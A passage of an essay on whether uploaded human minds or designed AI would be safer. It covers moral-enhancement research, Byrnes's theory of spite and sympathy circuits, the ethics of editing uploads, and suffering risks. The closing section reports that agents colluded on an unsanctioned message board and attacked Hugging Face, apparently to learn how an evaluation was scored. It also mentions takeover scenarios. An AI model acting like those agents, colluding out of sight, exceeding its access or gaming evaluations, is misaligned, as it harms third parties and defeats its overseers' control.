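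The philosopher John Harris objected that people deserve credit for behaving well only if they are free to behave badly. He also argued that racism depends on false beliefs, which people can correct by reasoning and education but not by taking a pill. Persson and Savulescu replied that people who are kind by temperament are no less free than cruel people, so a drug that gave others the same temperament wouldn't take away their freedom.

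That reply seems right for sadism, since hardly anyone who gets no pleasure from torture feels unfree. Harris's point about beliefs is stronger for hatred of a particular people. If a woman hates a people because she remembers their soldiers killing her father, reducing her capacity for anger would not correct her belief that all of them are to blame. Deleting the memory might end the hatred, but she would also lose some of what she remembers of her father.

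Nicholas Agar raised a different concern in 2015, that strengthening one part of moral psychology without the others could make people's judgement worse. Someone with much more empathy but the same sense of fairness might do anything to help the victim in front of them, even if it harmed people out of sight.

### What drugs and therapy have achieved

Molly Crockett and colleagues (2015) gave volunteers a single dose of a drug or a placebo and let them pay to prevent electric shocks to themselves or a stranger. People on a placebo gave up about 44 pence per shock to spare the stranger, while people on citalopram, a common antidepressant, gave up about 73 pence. But citalopram also made people pay more to spare themselves, so it may have increased their dislike of pain in general rather than their concern for others. In a second experiment, levodopa, which raises dopamine, removed people's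 usual tendency to pay more to spare a stranger than to spare themselves.

In 2012 Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues gave 36 white volunteers either a placebo or propranolol, a heart drug that dampens the physical effects of fear. Those on propranolol showed no racial bias in a test of quick associations, but the drug did not change the attitudes they expressed openly. The study was too small to offer more than a hint. Its mixed result and the poor record of the oxytocin trials suggest that no existing drug comes close to removing group bias.

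There is better evidence for drugs that improve self-control. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues examined the records of more than 25,000 Swedes with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and reported in 2012 that men committed about a third fewer crimes while taking medication for it.

Callousness has been much harder to treat. Althaus and Baumann conclude that there is no established treatment for malevolent traits, and cite a pessimistic review of psychopathy treatments by Grant Harris and Marnie Rice. In 1992 Rice, Harris and Catherine Cormier followed up men from an intensive group-therapy programme in a maximum-security hospital in Ontario. Among psychopaths, 77% of those in the programme committed another violent offence, compared with 55% of similar men who had gone to prison instead. The programme helped the other patients, but Rice and Harris suspected it had taught the psychopaths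 to manipulate people more skilfully. Its methods included LSD and shutting naked patients in a room together for days, so its failure with psychopaths doesn't show that better treatments can't work.

A centre in Wisconsin has had more success with violent teenage boys. In 2006 Michael Caldwell and colleagues reported that boys with psychopathic features who received intensive treatment there were about half as likely to be violent in the two years after release as similar boys who received the usual treatment. The boys were not assigned to the treatments at random, and the study measured their behaviour, not whether they had come to care about other people.

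Althaus and Baumann think that callous and manipulative people are probably more dangerous if they are not also impulsive, because they can plan ahead and hide what they are. A treatment that gave a cruel upload more self-control without making it less cruel could therefore make it more dangerous.

### Do sympathy and spite share a circuit?

Engineers could remove cruelty from an upload without removing kindness only if the brain produces the two separately enough. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, argues in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem make some events feel good and others bad, and that one of these circuits produces both compassion and spite.

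In Byrnes's account, when you notice another person, your brain briefly stops attending to your own bodily feelings and uses the same machinery to guess theirs. It also keeps a setting that runs from friend to enemy, and registers how much the encounter matters to you. In simplified form:

r = a × f × p

Here p is how good the other person seems to feel, and is negative if they are suffering. f is the friend-or-enemy setting, which is positive for friends and negative for enemies. a is how important the person seems, and r is how good the thought feels to you. If a friend is in pain, f is positive and p is negative, so r is negative and you feel bad. If an enemy is in pain, both are negative, so r is positive and you enjoy it.

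*Social drives 1*, a 2025 follow-up, divides the circuit's effects into four, depending on whether the other person is thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

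Byrnes calls the proposed circuit speculative, and nobody has found it in a human brain. It fits fairly well with a 2006 experiment in which Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 32 people while they watched other players receive painful shocks. When the victim had earlier played unfairly, men showed less of the brain activity associated with empathy and more activity in reward areas, especially if they wanted revenge. The change was much weaker in women. But such scans can't show whether the same cells produce both reactions.

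If the theory is right, schadenfreude may be easy to remove. Byrnes wants to give artificial minds edited versions of human social instincts, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he suggests never letting f fall below zero. Such a mind could feel sympathy or indifference, but never pleasure at another person's pain. He isn't worried about whether it would stand up to bullies, since it could fight them out of sympathy for their victims.

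Byrnes suspects that separate groups of cells handle reactions to friends and enemies, so removing one reaction needn't remove the other. But he also thinks that if people understand others' feelings by using their own emotional machinery, a mind that had never felt spite might have trouble recognising it in others. He suggests that such a mind might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. One commenter doubts that the two reactions can be separated, and expects any mind that learns to cooperate with allies to learn to compete with enemies too.

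Other traits may be harder to separate. Byrnes thinks that sympathy and the desire for approval come from exactly the same circuits, so a kind upload would probably also want people to admire it, as dictators do. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12*, he warns that some other good and bad drives may be "profoundly inextricable". Jealousy, for example, may be part of why people care about fairness.

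Byrnes's proposal concerns minds that would start life with the edited instincts, whereas an upload would already have decades of hatred or affection. His theory still gives fairly good reason to hope that editing would work on an upload, because he argues that people unlearn a desire once it stops leading to reward. If the woman who hates her father's killers no longer felt satisfaction at the thought of their suffering, her wish for revenge should gradually fade, even though she remembered everything. But she might still believe that they deserved to suffer, and act on that belief.

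### Kindness can still do harm

Removing spite completely would not prevent all group conflict. As in the earlier example of helping an insider at an outsider's expense, someone who is merely indifferent to outsiders will still hurt them if that is the only way to help an insider. Removing an upload's hostility would therefore protect outsiders only if the upload had a harmless way to help its own group and took it.

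To make the upload refuse, engineers would have to add concern for outsiders as well as remove malice. Making it more loving in general might not be enough, because that would also give it stronger reasons to fight for its friends, as the more generous football fans did in the game with no peaceful option.

More sympathy could even encourage dehumanization. *Social drives 1* points out that other people's suffering is unpleasant for anyone who sympathizes with them, which is a reason to help but also a reason to look away. People can protect themselves from the discomfort by deciding that the victims are enemies, don't matter, or aren't really people. An upload with very strong sympathy that stood to profit from hurting someone might be especially keen to believe this. Engineers would therefore have to change what uploads notice as well as what they feel.

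### Emma and the question of consent

Even if engineers could make these changes safely, they might have no right to. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests Emma by making her believe she has escaped and can copy herself or kill her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They use fear and anxiety to suppress unwanted thoughts, and make her averse to reflecting on her own values. By the time she goes on sale, she and her copies have been through billions of subjective years of this treatment.

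Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma, including deceiving her, confining her and destroying unsatisfactory versions of her. Two apply directly to editing. Brainwashing is systematically changing someone's beliefs and goals without their knowledge, and stunting is impairing someone's abilities for other people's benefit. Bradley and Saad think even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's would be enough to require a justification.

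The company could reply that Emma's life is good overall, or that an unsafe emulation would be worse for everybody. Bradley and Saad answer the first point with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example that helping a colleague get a pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. They answer the second by pointing out that people have often used benefits to insiders to justify atrocities against outsiders. The makers of uploads could make the same mistake by treating uploads cruelly in order to make them less cruel. Bradley and Saad don't rule out that someone could align such a being ethically.

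Emma, in particular, can't consent to the process that gives her a coherent mind, because she doesn't yet have one. Her consent also couldn't be informed, because the process depends on deceiving her. If she says afterwards that she approves, the company may have trained her to say so.

An adult volunteer is in a much better position. Before being scanned, he could ask that the copy not enjoy cruelty, and he would understand the request as well as anyone can. That seems closer to asking for treatment than to brainwashing. But the first volunteers couldn't know what the edit would do, because no one would have tried it. The copy might also regret the choice, and it is unclear whether the original can consent on behalf of someone who will live a separate life.

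Perhaps few people would volunteer to be edited. In 2008 Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked students which traits they would improve with a pill. Students were much less willing to change traits that seemed fundamental to who they were, and kindness and empathy were among the least popular choices. The people who most needed the edit might be the least willing to have it. Makers could require it as a condition of uploading, but a dying person with no other hope of survival would hardly be agreeing voluntarily.

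### Who would choose the edits?

The people choosing the edits would have the same biases as everyone else. Persson and Savulescu acknowledged that moral enhancement has this problem, because morally imperfect people would have to develop it and use it well. People tend to notice hostility in their enemies more readily than in themselves, so a committee might remove an upload's resentment of the committee's own country but overlook the upload's contempt for another country.

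Governments have already misused diagnoses of this kind. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed healthy dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed symptoms included a desire to reform society, and confined them in hospitals. Althaus and Baumann worry that governments might falsely brand their opponents psychopaths. They also warn that a regime could use genetic selection to breed out rebellion by calling it an antisocial tendency. Editing uploads would be faster, because the regime would not have to wait for a new generation to grow up.

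The same controls could also make uploads more hostile. An army that knew how to turn down a soldier's hatred could turn it up before a battle. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company prepares special editions of Emma for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

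## Would designed minds do better?

Suppose that one upload in a hundred would enjoy cruelty. That is a reason to prefer designed minds only if designed minds would be safer, just as a surgeon who loses one patient in a hundred is worth avoiding only if other surgeons lose fewer. Designed minds could differ enormously, and three kinds matter most here:

- A decent mind cares about everyone who can suffer. It has no group of its own to favour, and no spite.
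- An indifferent mind wants something that has nothing to do with people. The standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible.
- A distorted mind has values close to human ones, but with a serious error. It might want people to live for ever without caring whether they are in pain.

A designed mind that was certain to be decent would be a better choice than an upload of an ordinary person. People disagree about how likely engineers are to build one, and about whether an upload would be better than a designed mind that turned out indifferent or distorted.

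### Can anyone build a decent mind?

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley describes a properly aligned AI as having no wishes for itself and trying to survive only to go on helping people. Not even very good parents are that selfless, so no upload would meet this standard. Dearnaley also thinks uploading without an aligned AI to enforce the law is more likely to end in disaster than AI without uploading, and so disagrees with people who hope uploading will save us from dangerous AI.

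Much of this argument compares an ideal designed mind with real humans. Dearnaley accepts that building such an AI looks very hard, and that most people, who have a conscience, are less dangerous than a paperclip maximizer. If engineers fail to build an ideal mind, the choice is between uploads and whatever AI they built instead. Dearnaley's case against uploads then depends on uploads racing to improve themselves in a way the law can't restrain, but unaligned AIs could do the same.

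A mind with no evolutionary past could still be tribal. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) points out that engineers might program an AI to care only about humans, or only about minds sufficiently like theirs. It would then ignore the suffering of other software, much as people ignore outsiders. Impartial concern could also lead to suffering. Bostrom once estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost for each second that space colonization is delayed. An AI trying to maximize total happiness might take this figure literally and send out robots that suffer, if painless ones took longer to design.

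For a designed mind to be decent, the people who choose its goals must be decent too. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues that any method of making an AI pursue everyone's flourishing would work equally well for any other goal. Some person or group with such a method would therefore decide the future of the universe. If they hated a neighbouring people, an obedient AI could persecute that people without hating anyone itself. An upload of an ordinary soldier might refuse to take part in the persecution.

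Sharing out the power would not remove this problem. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI that gives every living human a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think some owners would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad doubt that AI should follow human preferences at all, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Designers could leave those preferences out, but they would be relying on their own judgement about whose preferences count, like a committee choosing how to edit an upload.

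### Why some researchers would have preferred uploads

Some early researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, would have preferred high-fidelity uploads to arrive before designed minds. The view of its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that value is fragile helps to explain why. He thinks a powerful mind could make the future worthless if it lacked just one part of what humans care about. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. Engineers would have to get every part right in a designed mind, but an accurate upload would already have them all.

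The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the reasoning behind this theory in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Two sets of goals can recommend the same actions in everyday life but different ones when someone has enough power to rearrange galaxies, because that person has far stranger options. In an example Carlsmith borrows from the blogger Scott Alexander, a utilitarian and a religious believer agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. With unlimited power, however, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer might have everyone sing hymns inside giant jewelled cubes.

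Carlsmith then applies the argument to people. If small differences in values ruin everything, most humans are paperclip maximizers from one another's point of view, and a stranger's upload would be hardly better than an alien AI. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. People might agree if they all thought for long enough, but Carlsmith considers this a convenient hypothesis that still needs defending. He does think a great many people would do much better than a paperclip maximizer, because they wouldn't kill everyone and would make the future pleasant to live in.

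If Carlsmith is right about people, value can't be as fragile as Yudkowsky's theory suggests, which also weakens the case against designed minds. Supporters of uploads can't easily claim that small differences in values are fatal in an AI but harmless between people. They could still argue that people differ from each other much less than a designed mind would differ from any of them, since people share genes, brain structure and much of their upbringing. This is plausible for an AI with arbitrary goals, but less so for one that has learned from human behaviour.

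There are also practical objections to waiting for uploads. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom noted that uploads would probably go on to build designed minds themselves, so the world would have to survive both changes instead of one. Research on emulation might also help somebody build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any person. Bostrom thought such an AI could be more dangerous than either an upload or an AI designed from first principles. It might, for instance, have a human desire for status but lack human sympathy.

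### Might an unaligned AI be a good successor?

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, disagreed with people who would be happy to leave the future to AI whatever it wanted. He suspected that they were picturing AIs as children who would grow up and make strange art of their own. He wrote that it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

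Christiano also treated whether an AI wants good things as a separate question from whether it can suffer. An AI that can suffer may deserve kind treatment and still make a terrible ruler, as many humans would. He thought that what an AI wants matters much more for the long-term future than whether it has feelings.

He could, however, imagine a good successor that nobody had aligned. Suppose that people simulated evolution until it produced a civilization, tested whether its members were nice, and then handed the real world over to them. If other civilizations followed the same policy, one of them might somewhere hand its world over to humanity. Like uploads, these successors would be evolved minds running as software, possibly with wars and feuds in their past. The plan would therefore depend on a good test of niceness, which is as hard to design for a simulated people as for human volunteers.

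*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more optimistic. It argues that people expect little value from unaligned AI largely because they picture the paperclip maximizer, and that this stereotype is misleading. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share human social and moral concepts. He considers the preference for human values over AI values largely arbitrary, and would give such AIs some control of the future, just as he would give some to human children who didn't share his exact values.

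Barnett is probably right about moral concepts, at least for AIs that learn from human writing. But understanding a moral concept is different from caring about it. A con artist understands trust very well. An AI that understood cruelty and kindness perfectly could be decent, indifferent or distorted, depending on its goals.

### Harm without malice

An indifferent mind might kill everyone to use the materials in their bodies. This would destroy everything people value, but the mind would have no wish to hurt anyone, and people would not suffer once they were dead. A cruel upload might preserve much more of human life, but keep people alive to torment them.

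Sotala and Gloor argue that there are fates worse than extinction for a civilization, just as there are fates worse than death for a person. They cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom considered incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed worse than death. Those answers are predictions, and some people may change their minds after living with these conditions. But few would doubt that long torture with no hope of rescue is worse than a quick death.

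*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues that the technical problem of aligning AI at least makes astronomical amounts of suffering very unlikely. Sotala and Gloor are less reassured. Pain helps animals avoid damage, and an AI might give its worker robots something similar if that were the most efficient way to control them. It might have less reason to give them joy. According to one theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape or attack, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that supplied its workers with everything they needed might not want them to build either. The result could be a huge population that often suffered and rarely felt joy.

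An indifferent AI might also simulate conscious people to study their psychology and then delete them, or rerun the evolution of life with all its starvation and disease. The amount of suffering would depend partly on what suffering requires. If fairly simple programs can suffer, such an AI could create vast numbers of victims by accident. These accidents would be rarer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

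Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, tried to compare these harms with the harms of a future shaped by human values. He made up the following scores, in arbitrary units, where a more negative number means more suffering.

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering robots and subprograms | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
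| Bizarre or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Simulations that people want for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Wild animals, real or simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Unforeseen ways of enlarging the universe or its computing power | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways of reducing suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The totals are too close, and the numbers too speculative, to show which future would be worse. Tomasik says the error bars are huge. A single assumption can also change the result. If the uncontrolled AI wanted to eliminate something, such as cancer, it might try to shrink the universe, and Tomasik would then replace the −100 with about +50, for a total of −60.

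Sadists account for only about 5% of the suffering that Tomasik attributes to the human-inspired future. Much more comes from people who don't mean any harm. Some want entertainment, such as violent games in which the monsters are conscious, and others fail to notice side effects, such as simulated spiders eating simulated insects on the ceiling at a party. These people treat software minds as outsiders whose feelings don't count. Tomasik's scores also reflect human empathy, since he expects people to run less painful experiments than an AI without empathy would.

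In an earlier essay, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) put the chance that human colonization of space would increase total suffering at about 70%. The estimate deliberately ignores happiness, so someone could accept it and still favor colonization. Tomasik also doesn't assume that a paperclip maximizer would cause less suffering, since it would need intelligent robots and experiments on sentient creatures to run its factories and do science. In his view, some uncontrolled AIs would cause significantly more suffering than a friendly one, and others less.

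Sotala and Gloor discuss two reasons to expect better from people. Ben West argues that people are mostly lazy rather than evil. They keep animals in factory farms because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. In this they resemble the players who hurt another group only when they had no peaceful way to help their own. Carl Shulman adds that future civilizations could devote resources to producing the most intense happiness or suffering possible. If both took the same energy to produce, even a slight general preference for kindness would lead to more happiness than suffering.

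An indifferent mind would have no reason to create happiness on purpose, so Shulman's argument favours uploads if most of them are at least slightly kind. But the argument is about totals, and a civilization with far more happiness than suffering could still contain billions of tortured minds.

### When an AI is almost right

Tomasik warns that an AI with nearly human values might be worse than one designed to maximize paperclips. Suppose its designers want it to create enormous numbers of happy simulated people, and it leaves out some detail to save computing power. Trillions of simulated people might then go mad or develop mental disorders. A paperclip maximizer would be very unlikely to make this mistake, because its goal involves nothing much like a human being. Tomasik therefore thinks the danger may be greatest when researchers know enough to give an AI roughly human values but not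 enough to keep control of it.

The errors could also come from human values themselves. Sotala and Gloor note that doctors and others in Victorian London opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they might cause improper sexual dreams. An AI that learned its values from history might give such concerns too much weight. It could also learn that many people enjoy watching criminals suffer, or once enjoyed gladiator fights, and conclude that cruelty was part of what humans want.

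If an AI contains a complete description of what people value, an even simpler programming error could make it try to produce the opposite. Yudkowsky has proposed never giving an AI such a description, so that even an AI with reversed goals wouldn't know which outcomes people would find worse than death. Sotala and Gloor also suggest a simple fallback goal that would take over if the main goal failed certain safety checks. Engineers could therefore make a designed mind's failures less horrible, even if they couldn't ensure that it succeeded.

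An upload can't have the protection that Yudkowsky proposes, because anyone who has been hurt, humiliated or bereaved knows a good deal about how to make other people suffer. But an upload has one advantage over a distorted mind, because the original person's behaviour over decades among other people is some evidence that their sympathy and conscience work. A distorted mind might seem fine until it had the power to act on its mistake. Power could expose faults in an upload too, but people know something about how power affects human beings.

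### How much should extreme suffering count?

Which mind looks best depends partly on how bad a future full of torture would be compared with how good a happy one would be. The next table values a good future at 100 and everyone's painless death at zero. Its chances are invented to show how the ranking can change.

| Mind in control | Chance of a good future | Chance everyone dies | Chance of a horrific future | Value if horror is −100 | Value if horror is −1,000 | Value if horror is −10,000 |
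|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | 60% | 39% | 1% | 59 | 50 | −40 |
| Distorted mind | 20% | 75% | 5% | 15 | −30 | −480 |
| Indifferent mind that seldom creates suffering | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | −0.1 | −1 | −10 |
| Indifferent mind that often creates suffering | 0% | 95% | 5% | −5 | −50 | −500 |

If a horrific future is as bad as a good one is good, the upload ranks first and the distorted mind second. If it is ten times as bad, the upload still ranks first, but the distorted mind falls below the less harmful indifferent mind. The upload and that indifferent mind rank equally when a horrific future is about 67 times as bad, and at 100 times the indifferent mind ranks above the upload.

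The upload is always a better choice than the indifferent mind that often creates suffering, because it has a better chance of leading to a good future and a smaller chance of leading to a horrific one. So even someone who cares above all about preventing torture can't decide whether indifference is better than a small risk of cruelty without knowing whether an indifferent AI would produce suffering as a by-product.

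Sotala and Gloor explain how moral theories differ in weighing happiness against suffering. Classical utilitarians would use a ratio of one to one, since they think 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. Prioritarians give extra weight to whoever is worst off. Some people think no amount of happiness can make up for torture. On that view, only the chance of a horrific future matters, so the indifferent mind is the better choice because it is less likely to lead to one. Others think we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more happy people, so the vast populations that space colonization might support would count for little in favour of the upload.

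People who focus on suffering don't have to welcome extinction, because they can still object to the killing of everyone now alive. The table values those deaths at zero, but if we counted them as −50, the upload and the less harmful indifferent mind would score almost the same even in the last column, at −59.5 and −59.95.

### What today's AI shows

Present-day AI has no ancestors who fought over land or status, but this has not made it behave well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It published these findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

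The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. They apparently attacked the company because doing so was useful, which looks much more like indifference than hatred. The attack also shows that hundreds of designed minds can act together against outsiders without evolved loyalty to a group. Designed minds can also pick up human partiality. In 2024 Tiancheng Hu and colleagues reported that many language models, which learn from human text, completed sentences beginning "We are" more favourably than those beginning "They are".

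Many current models nevertheless seem friendly in ordinary use. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), the podcast host Liron Shapira says he was struck by this when using Anthropic's coding tool. Byrnes, whose theory of human social instincts suggested a way to edit out spite, still expects superintelligent AI to be ruthless and sociopathic by default. He thinks a different, more brain-like kind of AI will replace today's models. If so, the friendliness of current models is weak evidence about the minds that might compete with uploads for control.

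Good manners are also weak evidence about current models' motives. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".
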